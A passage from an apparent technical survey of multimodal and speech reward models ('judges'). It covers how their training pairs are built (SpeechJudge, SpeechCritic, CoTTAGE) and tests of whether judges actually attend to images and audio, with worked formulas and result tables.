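| Public pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mixture | 62.4 | 80.8 | 65.5 |

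Most of the gain on VL-RewardBench came from the public pairs. The searched pairs mainly improved results on M-JudgeBench, which contrasts correctness and length in a similar way. Neither set had much effect on Multimodal RewardBench. The main comparison lacks a judge trained by reinforcement learning on public pairs alone, so it does not show how much the searched pairs contributed to the result in the last row.

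The searched pairs did correct one fault. After training on public pairs, the older model LLaVA-v1.6 got worse at comparing responses of unequal length, and its score fell from 40.9 to 23.2 percent. Adding the searched pairs raised the score to 46.0 percent.

### Human scores with machine-written reasons

People can also supply the scores and leave the explanations to a model. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Cottage*, did this for general sounds generated from text. Their judge, CoTTAGE, rates how well a clip matches its description and how good it sounds. Human ratings of the match already existed for the training clips, but the researchers had to collect ratings of sound quality. Five people rated each of 10,362 clips from 1 to 5, for $0.40 per batch of ten clips plus one hidden check. The payments for accepted ratings come to about

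10,362 × 5 / 10 × $0.40 = $2,072,

before fees. A single rating had a reliability of about 0.32, almost the same as Broukhim and colleagues found for listeners to spoken replies, and the average of five had a reliability of 0.70.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then received each clip with its human score and wrote reasoning that led to that score, under instructions not to mention that it had been given the score. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was trained to produce the reasoning and then the score. This keeps the human verdict, but the reasons may be invented, because Gemini had to give some even when people disliked a clip for no obvious reason.

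Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward based on comparisons. The judge scores every clip eight times, which gives an average and a spread. For a score s of clip A, the predicted chance that A is better than B is

P(A better than B) = Φ((s − average for B) / √(variance for A + variance for B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the judge gives A a 3.5, its average for B is 3.0, and the two variances add up to 0.25. The fraction is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84. If people rated A higher, the reward for this comparison is √0.84 = 0.92, and if they rated B higher it is √0.16 = 0.40. When the judge's scores vary a lot, the prediction moves towards 0.5 and a mistake costs less.

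CoTTAGE agreed with human raters better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the reasons used to train it. On the XACLE test set, CoTTAGE's ratings of how well sound matched text had a correlation of 0.685 with human ratings, compared with 0.551 for Gemini and 0.162 for the untrained Qwen model. On PAM-Audio, where different people rated sound quality, the correlations were 0.611, 0.404 and 0.221. CoTTAGE's lead over older tools is smaller there, since an automatic measure also called PAM reached 0.587. In blind comparisons, excluding ties, raters preferred CoTTAGE's explanations to the untrained model's 75.7 percent of the time for text match and 63.4 percent for sound quality. The tests include no version trained on the scores alone, so the reasons may have added little to CoTTAGE's accuracy.

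Human labels can also be used to train a model that then labels many more pairs. *V2A-DPO* (Chan, Gang and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that add sound to silent video. Annotators sorted 10,000 generated clips into good, medium and bad, and a small network called AudioScore learned to predict these categories from five automatic measures, such as synchronisation and the match with the video. The generator then made five soundtracks for each of 50,000 videos, and AudioScore picked the one most likely to be good and the one most likely to be bad. Filtering left about 46,000 pairs. Because none of the five measures captures whether sound is pleasing or immersive, the researchers added 2,000 pairs labelled by people.

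These pairs trained the generator directly, without a separate judge. For MMAudio, one of the two generators, the average timing error fell from 0.44 to 0.35 seconds. But synchronisation is one of AudioScore's inputs, so the training had rewarded better synchronisation. Similarity to real recordings, which is not an input, also improved. Chan and colleagues report no listening test, so the effect of the 2,000 human pairs on aesthetic appeal is unknown. SpeechCritic, a speech judge, instead uses human comparisons to correct the machine's labels.

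### Flaws one can plant and flaws people mind

Constructed pairs may teach a judge to find only the errors a developer thinks of planting. People may care about other things, such as an awkward emphasis in a voice or a picture that is accurate but dull. M-JudgeBench gives this concern some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro found planted errors in 92 to 99 percent of pairs, but it chose correctly in only 70 to 74 percent of pairs made up of a right and a wrong solution that one model had written and nobody had altered. For GPT-4o, the ranges were 70 to 97 percent and 55 to 59 percent. The planted errors are in easier questions, which explains part of the gap, but a judge could evidently learn to find them and still miss many natural mistakes.

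Tests with human labels support the same conclusion. The self-trained judge's and M-Judger's scores barely changed either on the parts of Multimodal RewardBench that depend most on experts' opinions or unfamiliar material, or on the benchmark as a whole. The best counter-evidence is the self-trained judge's gain of about 20 points on VL-RewardBench's general questions, which include human votes from WildVision. However, some of the other labels in that group began as GPT-4V's ratings, and the judge's final score was at the level of guessing. LLaVA-Critic's gain on human votes is more convincing, but it learned from real responses and partly from human preferences, so its gain provides little evidence about planted flaws.

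For sound, Lin, Hsu and colleagues checked whether existing signals could replace human ratings of quality. They compared the ratings with human scores for how well each clip matched its text and with four automatic predictions of aesthetic quality, and found no correlation above 0.34. A developer could add hiss to a clean clip and label the result worse, but the pair would cover only one of the things listeners notice. Constructed pairs are a reasonable way to train a judge to check facts in answers about images, but for taste and naturalness, the $2,072 spent on CoTTAGE's quality ratings is probably better value than a much larger set of planted errors.

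## Two speech judges: 99,000 human comparisons against 300

Two speech judges built on the same open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, used very different amounts of human labelling. Zhang and colleagues collected human comparisons of 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips and trained their judge, SpeechJudge-GRM, on part of them. For *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had people label only 315 comparisons for development and used these to correct a commercial model. That model then labelled more than 10,000 comparisons to train their judge.

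### From 99,000 pairs to 42,000

For SpeechJudge, six open speech synthesisers read texts in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two, each time copying the voice in a short recording. Some recordings were ordinary speech, and others were emotional, accented, whispered or taken from a video game. Annotators from a specialised company in China marked whether each clip in a pair matched its text. They then chose the clip that sounded more natural and said whether the difference was slight or large, or declared a tie. About half the pairs needed a third annotator because the first two disagreed.

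Even with ties excluded, two randomly chosen annotators picked the same clip only 69.0 percent of the time. For ordinary voices, they agreed on 74.4 percent of Chinese pairs and 61.7 percent of English ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to most of the annotators being native Mandarin speakers. The finished judge shows a similar gap: it was right on 85.4 percent of pairs in which an ordinary Chinese voice read Chinese and 69.8 percent of those in which an English voice read English.

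Filtering removed more than half of the 99,000 pairs before training. Taking the majority vote and removing ties left 79,000. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a clip with many misread words tended to lose even if it sounded natural, so they kept only pairs in which the two clips' word error rates, measured by speech-recognition software, differed by less than 12 percentage points. Of the remaining 44,000 pairs, 42,000 were used for training, 1,000 for choosing between versions of the judge, and 1,000 for the test, SpeechJudge-Eval. If the labels were worth $70,000, each pair used cost about $1.60.

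### Training in two stages

Without training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B judged 60.6 percent of the test pairs correctly. Asking it to reason first lowered its accuracy to 52.9 percent, and showing it solved examples also lowered it. Reinforcement learning needs some good judgements to reward, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate judgements they gave it.

For each of the 42,000 training pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an assessment of intonation, pacing, articulation and overall naturalness, then scored both clips from 1 to 10. Its preference matched the human label on 25,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was then fine-tuned, with supervision, to reproduce the judgements for those pairs. *UniSRM* (2026), another speech judge built on the same base model, also uses reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

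The second stage used the 17,000 pairs on which Gemini had disagreed with people. The judge wrote eight judgements of each pair, and each one earned 1 point if it chose the clip that people preferred and −1 if it did not. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight. If two judgements are right and six are wrong, the average is

(2 × 1 + 6 × (−1)) / 8 = −0.5.

The right judgements are then 1.5 points above average and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.5 below it and become less likely. The reward does not depend on the written reasons, so the judge can learn to argue differently from Gemini.

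These pairs contain what a judge could not learn from Gemini, but probably also a disproportionate share of doubtful labels. Gemini agreed with people on about 60 percent of the training pairs, compared with 70.5 percent of the test pairs when it reasoned in the same way. The test set contains only pairs with unanimous votes, while the training set includes many decided by two votes to one.

| Judge | Accuracy on SpeechJudge-Eval (%) |
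|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 69.1 |
| Scalar judge, trained on the 42,000 pairs | 72.7 |
| Generative judge, first stage only | 75.3 |
| Generative judge, both stages | 77.2 |
| Generative judge, majority of ten verdicts | 79.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the general models tested. Automatic measures did poorly. Choosing the clip with the lower word error rate was right 57.9 percent of the time, and UTMOS, a standard predictor of mean opinion scores, was right 53.7 percent of the time.

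### Did the written reasons help?

The scalar judge used the same base model and human labels as the generative judge but scored 4.5 points lower. That gap is probably real, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.8 points even if the two judges made their mistakes independently. The 1.9-point gain in the second stage could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues credit the written reasoning, but the generative judge had other advantages. It processed both clips together, while a scalar judge usually scores each clip alone. Its training data also included 25,000 analyses by Gemini, which the scalar judge's did not. Testing a judge that processes both clips together but gives only a verdict would help separate these causes.

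Huo and colleagues ran a control of that sort on their own task. Their judge was right 70.7 percent of the time when trained on verdicts alone, the same as when it was also trained to write reasons. This was a single training run with a small test, but it suggests that processing the clips together may matter more than explaining the choice. Processing them together also makes position bias possible. Li and colleagues found that reversing the order of the clips changed VoiceJudge's preference in 7.4 percent of pairs, even though it returns numerical scores.

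Shen and colleagues provide better evidence that reasoning helps. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to rate conversations, once on scores alone and once on reasons followed by scores. On speech from a system absent from the training data, the correlation with human ratings was 0.252 without reasons and 0.465 with them. Part of the gain may come from averaging 16 ratings per recording for the second figure. The reasons were also unusually concrete, because GPT-4o wrote the training examples from software measurements of each vowel's pitch, loudness and length. Leaving the pitch measurements out of the examples lowered the correlation by more than 0.12.

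Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *From Scores to Preferences*. They turned existing mean opinion scores into 55,333 training pairs and trained several judges from the same model, Qwen2-Audio. On 9,240 test pairs, the scalar judge was right 80.0 percent of the time and the best ordinary generative judge 77.6 percent. The generative judge reached 78.1 percent when the reward was changed to account for the gap between the two clips' scores.

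The disagreement may come from how the labels were collected. Cao and colleagues paired clips that had already been scored individually, and a scalar judge tries to predict that kind of score. SpeechJudge's annotators compared two clips directly and could weigh one fault against another. Cao and colleagues also count it as an error when a judge gives both clips the same score, which hurts a judge that gives round scores out of ten more than one that gives long decimals.

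Research on text judges is also inconclusive. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar judges did better at seven to eight billion parameters, but generative judges improved more with size. In *RRC* (2026), a generative judge ranked responses much better than a scalar judge trained on the same labels, but was only slightly better when its preferences were converted into a numerical reward. Scalar judges are still used for speech. According to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), the only reward for that expressive speech model came from a scalar judge trained on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

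### SpeechJudge as a reward

Zhang and colleagues first tried their judges on best-of-N selection. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B produced 100 spoken versions of each difficult sentence, and a judge picked one. Listeners preferred the judge's choice more often than they preferred a random version, and the generative judge's choices did better than the scalar judge's.

They then used the judge to train a small speech synthesiser that had played no part in the dataset. Experienced speech researchers compared each trained version with the original on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means slightly more natural. Training directly on the human-labelled pairs gave an improvement of 0.16. Using the judge to relabel pairs from an older dataset gave 0.21, and using it to judge new clips during training gave 0.25. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.1, so all three versions improved, but the test cannot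 show that training with the judge works better than training directly on the human labels used to build it.

Recognising real speech turned out to be a different skill from judging naturalness. Zhang and colleagues paired 500 recordings by two English voice actors with copies made by a commercial synthesiser, and treated the human recording as the more natural one. The generative judge chose the human recording 62.4 percent of the time and the scalar judge 50.4 percent, which they take as evidence that the generative judge handles unfamiliar speech better. But detectors of fake audio scored about 99 percent, even though they did worse than guessing when judging naturalness on SpeechJudge-Eval. Like ESDR-Bench, this test is little evidence of how well a judge chooses between two synthetic voices.

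### What a year did to the judge

Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, retested SpeechJudge-GRM in November 2026 on 400 Chinese pairs from its original test and 207 new pairs made by four newer synthesisers. Ten people judged each new pair, and the pair stayed in the test if at least seven chose the same clip.

| Judge | Original Chinese pairs (%) | New pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 83.0 | 58.5 |
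| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| MiMo-Audio, untrained | 68.4 | 54.0 |
| MiMo-Audio, trained by Song and colleagues | 84.4 | 65.4 |

The new pairs are harder because the voices differ less and seldom misread a word. But SpeechJudge-GRM's score fell 24.5 points between the tests and Gemini's only 12.5, so the added difficulty can't explain the whole drop. SpeechJudge-GRM had evidently learned some patterns that worked better on the older synthesisers. Each figure in the last column is uncertain by six or seven points because it is based on only 207 pairs.

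The human labels seem to have stayed useful longer than the judge. Song and colleagues trained MiMo-Audio, a different open model, on 11,947 pairs from SpeechJudge's public data, and its accuracy on the new voices rose by 11.4 points. The gain can't be credited to the human labels alone, because other models had added detailed reports on where in each clip the differences occurred. Still, a team that pays for comparisons has good reason to keep the recordings and individual votes, so it can retrain the judge when a better base model appears.

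### SpeechCritic's 315 comparisons

SpeechCritic addresses a task like dubbing. The judge receives an English line and two Japanese versions of it, and picks the better version overall. It also compares them on five qualities: similarity to the original speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. It can give a tie on any of these qualities but not overall.

Twenty native Japanese speakers who understood English supplied the human labels, usually three for each comparison. They labelled 315 comparisons for development and 290 for the final test. Huo and colleagues wanted a model to label the training set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall accuracy of the general models they tried. Its main fault was that it chose ties too rarely, in only 19.8 percent of its judgements of individual qualities, compared with 55.1 percent for people.

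Speech software can measure some of these qualities, but the measurements may not match what people hear. Huo and colleagues tried 14 measurements. For each one, they fitted a simple statistical model on four fifths of the development comparisons and predicted people's verdicts on the remaining fifth, rotating the held-out fifth until they had covered every comparison. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, which is the average of separate scores for the three possible verdicts (A, tie or B). Each verdict's score combines how many of its true cases were correctly predicted with how many predictions of that verdict were right. Always predicting a tie therefore scores badly even when ties are common.

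| Quality | Measurement kept | Score from verdict frequencies alone | Score with the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | similarity of voices | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Emotion | difference in emotional intensity | 19.2 | 36.0 |
| Timing | difference in length and rhythm | 18.6 | 54.7 |
| Pronunciation | character error rate | 26.7 | 50.6 |
| Audio faults | none | – | – |

None of the existing quality predictors improved on the frequencies for audio faults, so Gemini received no hint about these faults. The evidence for the speaker measurement is weak because its gain is small, and trying several measurements on the same few hundred comparisons makes it easier for one to look useful by luck.

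### A timing hint, worked through

For timing, the measurement adds two differences from the English line. One is the difference in length, as a fraction of the original. The other compares how loudness rises and falls, after stretching one recording to align it with the other. A lower total is better, so the sign is reversed before the calculation. If Δ is A's value minus B's, the probabilities of the three verdicts are

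(P(A), P(tie), P(B)) = softmax(α + β × (Δ − μ) / σ).

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of Δ in the development set. α and β each contain three numbers, one per verdict, fitted to the human choices. Softmax raises e to the power of each result and divides each power by the sum of all three, so the three probabilities add up to 1.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the English line lasts 4.0 seconds, version A 4.2 and version B 5.2. The differences in length are 0.05 and 0.30. If the rhythm differences are 0.10 and 0.15, the totals are 0.15 and 0.45, and

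Δ = −0.15 − (−0.45) = 0.30.

With μ = 0 and σ = 0.20, the standardised gap is 1.5. If α is (0, 0.6, 0) and β is (1, 0, −1), the three results are 1.5, 0.6 and −1.5, and their exponentials are 4.48, 1.82 and 0.22. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 6.53, gives probabilities of 69 percent for A, 28 percent for a tie and 3 percent for B. If both versions had fitted the English line equally well, Δ would be 0 and the probabilities would be 26, 48 and 26 percent, making a tie the most likely verdict.

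Gemini receives these percentages as hints, along with the three recordings, the transcripts and the definitions of the five qualities. It may overrule a hint after listening. It then writes its observations and verdicts, which become a training example.

### What the hints changed

Huo and colleagues tested the hints on 272 comparisons not used in the calibration. Gemini's average macro-F1 over the five qualities rose from 42.3 to 48.5. The average gap between Gemini's share of ties and people's shrank from 35.2 to 24.8 percentage points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce improvements this large.

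Overall accuracy did not detectably improve. It went from 71.3 to 69.9 percent, and the uncertainty range for the change is from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 4. There was no hint about the overall winner, and judging small differences better does not necessarily change which version wins.

Gemini also still gave too few ties on some qualities. On pronunciation, its share of ties rose from 21 to 47 percent, compared with 70 percent for the human majority. On timing, its share rose only from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 40 percent for the human majority, even though timing had the most informative measurement. A useful baseline would take verdicts from the calibrated measurements alone, to show how much Gemini's listening adds.

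A few human labels can also correct a judge's results without changing the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with two rates estimated from human labels: sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The corrected share of good outputs is

(share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

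If a judge accepts 60 percent of clips, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected share is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50 percent. For a judge close to guessing, the denominator approaches zero, and small errors in sensitivity or specificity become large errors in the result. It is then better to have people rate the test outputs directly. *The RAT* (2026), which studies text systems that search for documents, similarly concludes that many machine labels cannot replace a modest number of human ones when the judge accepts too many bad outputs.

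### Learning from imperfect labels

Gemini labelled 11,824 comparisons for SpeechCritic, and filtering left 9,797. Huo and colleagues trained on 7,840 of them because the full set gave slightly lower accuracy. The difference is too small to rely on.

They compared three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning copies Gemini's written judgements. In on-policy distillation, the judge writes its own judgement while a second model, the teacher, reads along and gives its own probabilities for every next word, and training moves the judge's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teachers also received a summary of evidence from the machine labels. Reinforcement learning gave the judge 1 point for the right overall winner and −1 for the wrong one. When the winner was right, it added 0.3 times the average score on the qualities that had a clear winner, with each again counting as 1 or −1. A judgement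 that got the overall winner and two of three such qualities right would earn

1 + 0.3 × (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1.1.

The next table gives the results on the 290 test comparisons. "Clear" comparisons are those where at least 80 percent of listeners agreed on the overall winner, and "split" comparisons are the rest.

| Training | Overall accuracy (%) | Clear (%) | Split (%) | Macro-F1, five qualities |
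|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5 | 81.8 | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 71.8 | 85.7 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Distillation from the fine-tuned judge | 71.7 | 85.1 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.8 | 87.3 | 54.7 | 44.6 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement | 73.9 | 85.9 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

The untrained model scored far below random guessing, mainly because it usually declared an overall tie, which the rules forbid. Fine-tuning fixed this and brought most of the improvement. The later gains in overall accuracy are less certain, since a test of 290 comparisons has a margin of error of about five points.

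The losses on individual qualities are easier to explain. Reinforcement learning did not reward the fine-tuned judge for recognising ties, so it became worse at recognising them. Qwen3-Omni-30B had never learned the five definitions, and its student acquired that weakness as well as the teacher's better ability to pick the overall winner. Without the summary of evidence, the same teacher produced a judge with only 56.8 percent overall accuracy.

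For comparison, a randomly chosen listener matches the majority 85.8 percent of the time, although the majority includes that listener's own vote. The trained judges do little better than chance on comparisons that split the listeners. A developer could use a trained judge to discard clearly worse versions of a line and leave close decisions to people.

After training only on Japanese, the judge scored 65.9 percent on a Spanish test, almost the same as a judge trained on Spanish (66.0 percent) and higher than untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.9 percent). On VOX-DUB, an outside set of comparisons between commercial dubbing systems, the best SpeechCritic judge, a small model, had an average macro-F1 of 38.8, close to Gemini's 40.0. Both were far below the human range of 57 to 77.

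Huo and colleagues show that the hints improved Gemini's labels, but they do not report a judge trained on labels made without hints. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the central idea, because the finished judge might have been nearly as good without the 315 comparisons, at least at picking the overall winner.

### Comparing the two routes

Several people judged each comparison in both projects, so there were more human judgments than labelled comparisons. The table gives totals for SpeechJudge and for the Japanese version of SpeechCritic.

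| | SpeechJudge | SpeechCritic |
|---|---|---|
| People labelling | 69 | 20 |
| Comparisons labelled by people | 99,000 | 605 |
| Individual human judgements | about 246,500 | about 2,270 |
| Main training set | 42,000 pairs with human labels | 7,840 comparisons with machine labels |
| Test set | 1,000 pairs, full agreement | 290 comparisons, majority vote |

SpeechJudge used about 108 times as many judgements as SpeechCritic, but each SpeechCritic judgement took more work. Its listeners heard three recordings and answered six questions, while SpeechJudge's annotators heard two clips and answered three questions. Counting answers instead of judgements reduces the ratio to about 54. SpeechCritic's total may also be incomplete, because Huo and colleagues do not state whether people or Gemini labelled the 651 examples used in its reinforcement learning.

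The accuracies of 77.2 and 73.9 percent cannot be compared because the tests used different tasks, languages and listeners. One judge chose the more natural of two clips, and the other chose the better version of an English line. SpeechJudge-Eval also contains only pairs on which all listeners agreed, whereas listeners disagreed on about 40 percent of SpeechCritic's test comparisons.

A fair experiment could use SpeechJudge's public data to train four judges from the same base model. The first would train on all 42,000 human labels. For the second, researchers would calibrate a machine labeller with 300 of those labels and have it label the remaining pairs. The third would train on labels from the same machine without calibration, and the fourth on the 300 human labels alone. Researchers would test all four on the original 1,000 pairs and on a large new set from current synthesisers.

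The 300-label method might do worse in that experiment than it did on dubbing. Its hints depend on measurements that agree with human judgement, and in dubbing, software can measure whether a Japanese line is too long for the English one. For naturalness, the best automatic measure Zhang and colleagues tried was right only 60.8 percent of the time, so the 300 labels would be calibrating much less reliable measurements.

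## Checking that the judge looks and listens

A judge can agree with people without using the picture or the recording. In many preference pairs the better answer is also the more detailed or more fluent one, so a judge that rewards detail and fluency will often pick it. Its benchmark score is then a poor guide to how it would treat a detailed answer that is wrong. A developer can test for this by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes. The table lists six such checks.

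| Check | What the developer changes | Result to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove | blanks the picture or drops the sound | accuracy falls clearly |
| 2. Swap | substitutes a picture or recording from another example | accuracy falls clearly |
| 3. Alter one fact | changes a visible or audible detail, in the input or in a response | the verdict follows the fact |
| 4. Alter an irrelevant property | changes only loudness or length | the verdict stays the same |
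| 5. Reverse | presents the second output first | the same output wins |
| 6. Compare | has people judge the same changes | judge and people respond alike |

### Removing or swapping the picture

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou and colleagues ran the first check on six vision-language models. On pairs from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5 percent of the time with the picture and 65.5 percent without it. On VL-RewardBench the figures were 61.1 and 57.9 percent. No model gained much more than four points from the picture on either benchmark.

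The gain may be this small because the judge neglects the picture or because the pairs don't require it. To separate these causes, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, that is, gave more explanation, facts or detail. They didn't show it the picture and told it to disregard correctness. People had preferred the more informative answer in about 68 percent of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so a judge that always picked that answer, without seeing any picture, would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o did.

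GPT-4o was right on 85.3 percent of those pairs. On the other 32 percent, where people preferred the less informative answer, it was right only 26.3 percent of the time. The two figures combine to give its overall score:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4 percent,

which matches the reported score apart from rounding. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4o would have scored about 56 percent.

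Zou and colleagues call the difference of 59 points informativeness bias. Length explains only part of it, since the difference was still 44.6 points among pairs of similar length. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for informativeness, which may inflate its own figure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a difference of 40.6 points on the same labels.

Judges make some of these errors even when they can interpret the picture correctly. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the picture does not show. One answer points this out, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the picture did not show the name.

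Blanking the picture is a crude test, because a judge can react to a missing picture without having checked any details. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compared blank pictures with pictures swapped in from other examples. Four commercial judges changed their verdicts on 77 percent of items when the picture was blank, but on only 57 percent when it was swapped. Four general open models changed theirs on 24 percent of items with a blank picture and 41 percent with a swapped one. A developer who ran only the blank-picture test would overestimate how much attention the commercial judges pay to what a picture contains.

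### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

To reduce informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, a procedure that needs no training. The judge first rewrites both answers, correcting claims that contradict the picture, removing those it cannot support, and adding a note to explain why. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the picture does not confirm the exact model. The judge then merges the two corrected answers into a single reference and compares the original answers with it.

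In a simpler method, the judge answers the question and uses its own answer as the reference. The table shows how both methods changed GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent.

| Method | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3 | 26.3 | 66.5 |
| Own answer as reference | 80.7 | 31.8 | 65.1 |
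| BIRCH | 90.1 | 45.3 | 75.8 |

When the judge used its own answer as the reference, it rejected true details only because that answer had left them out. The BIRCH reference starts from the candidates, so it keeps their correct details.

The improvement is large for a change in instructions, but 45.3 percent is still worse than guessing. BIRCH also depends on the judge's ability to correct the answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a weaker model, improved only from 56.2 to 59.5 percent. The extra step increased the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in a test with a small open model. Zou and colleagues also corrected some of the benchmark's human labels by hand, so these scores are not directly comparable with other published results.

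### Altering one fact

The third check tests whether the judge reacts to a specific detail. Park, Choi and colleagues used it to show that judges often follow a response's text over their own reading of the picture, which they call perceptual judgement bias. They then turned the check into training data by building 3,000 sets of three responses from the image preference set MMPR. In each set, the first response is correct, the second contains a wrong visual detail, and the third contains faulty reasoning as well. A program discarded cases in which the alteration had not changed the intended detail.

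Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for ranking the three responses in that order. The exact order earned 1 point and the reverse order earned 0. Swapping two adjacent responses earned two thirds of a point, so a judge that put the visually wrong response just ahead of the correct one still received partial credit. The other two orders earned one third.

This training cut FLEX-Judge's error rate on altered responses from 23.5 to 14.3 percent. Errors from misreading the picture fell from 9.4 to 6.7 percent, and those from following the text from 14.1 to 7.6 percent. About 70 percent of the improvement therefore came from making better use of what the judge could already see.

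The test alterations closely resemble the training ones, which favours the trained judge. The benefit was much smaller on ordinary human preferences. Park, Choi and colleagues compared 10,000 training examples made by their method with 10,000 from MMPR, using the same pairwise reward. Accuracy without ties rose from 62.3 percent to 64.4 percent with the altered responses and to 64.1 percent with the MMPR pairs. This comparison measured only general agreement with people, so it does not show how much the MMPR pairs would have reduced perceptual errors.

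For sound, a developer can damage a clean recording and check whether the judge prefers the original. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of automatic quality predictors this way on 500 clips. The predictors preferred the original to a noisy copy more than 98 percent of the time, and to a copy with inserted pauses more than 92 percent of the time. But when both clips were clean and came from different commercial synthesisers, no predictor chose the listeners' favourite in more than 53 percent of pairs. SpeechJudge's generative judge chose it in 45 percent.

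People also found those pairs hard. When Asonitis and colleagues randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair into halves, the two halves picked the same winner only 53 percent of the time, so the low scores are partly due to unreliable labels. Still, a judge that passes the third check may be useless for choosing between two good recordings.

### Did the judge ignore the detail, or fail to see it?

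A developer can alter the picture instead of the response. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that this version of the check can make a sound judge look faulty, because an unchanged verdict may mean either that the judge ignored the picture or that the edit was too hard to make out. They propose running a second test on the original picture to tell the two apart.

In one of their datasets, each item is a map of the United States with one state highlighted, and the task is to name that state's capital. Suppose the map highlights Colorado. In the detection test, the judge scores two written answers, one ending in Denver and one in Cheyenne. A judge that reads the map should give Denver the higher score. In the edit test, the map highlights Wyoming instead, and the judge scores the Cheyenne answer again. That answer is now right, so the verdict on it should change.

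The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such edits, minus the share that change when the developer only saves the picture in a different encoding. The subtraction corrects for verdicts that would have changed anyway. A judge that ignored the picture would have a grounding score of about 0 and, if the wording contained no clues, would pass the detection test at most half the time.

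Two real results show how to use the tests together. On 22 maps, Llama-3.2-Vision had a grounding score of 0.00 but a detection rate of 1.00. It must have been reading the original maps, since judges working without the picture had detection rates of at most 0.64. On 100 charts, Qwen3-VL-8B had a grounding score of 0.04 and a detection rate of 0.21. This second result doesn't show that the judge read the charts, because a judge that ignored them and often gave both answers the same score could get those numbers.

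Khanbayov and Kurban also estimate how much of a low score comes from missed edits:

missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − changes after re-encoding.

Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o had a detection rate of 0.65 and a grounding score of 0.43, and it changed about 9 percent of its verdicts after re-encoding. The formula gives 0.65 − 0.43 − 0.09 = 0.13, so in about 13 percent of cases GPT-4o's reading was good enough for the original picture but not for the edited one. This is a simplification, because the formula assumes that a verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading of one detail matches the answer.

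The tests covered nine judges on four datasets. In six of the 36 judge-dataset pairs, the grounding score was below 0.20 even though the detection rate was above 0.5. Most pairs did not produce a false alarm, but false alarms were common enough to justify the second test.

Llama-3.2-Vision's zero may have a different cause from the one the argument suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban found that on the maps, the threshold for turning a score into a verdict could hide changes in the score. Llama's score may have changed in response to the edit without crossing the threshold, in which case the zero would be a result of the scoring rule. Either way, it would be a mistake to reject the judge because of the zero.

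Neither test predicted how well a judge selects outputs. VisualPRM-8B had a better average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both tests, but when the judges had to pick the best of several answers about charts, it chose a visually wrong one 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who wants a judge for best-of-N selection therefore has to test selection itself. The objection does not apply to the perceptual errors that Park, Choi and colleagues measured, because they altered the responses and did not change the pictures.

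### Changing only loudness, length or mood

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo and colleagues applied the fourth and sixth checks to six speech judges, five of which can compare two clips. They also had 15 listeners judge a sample of the same pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the altered clip, counting a tie as half a win. A share of 0.50 means no preference, and a dash marks a comparison the listeners did not make.

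| Altered clip, compared with the original | Judges, average | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Same meaning in a fuller sentence | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Padded with silence | 0.41 | – |
| Same words spoken twice | 0.46 | – |
| Happy instead of neutral | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Raising a clip's level by 6 decibels doubles the signal's amplitude and changes nothing else. All five judge models preferred the louder clip, and so did the human listeners. Loudness does not make the voice itself better, so agreement with people is the wrong standard for this check.

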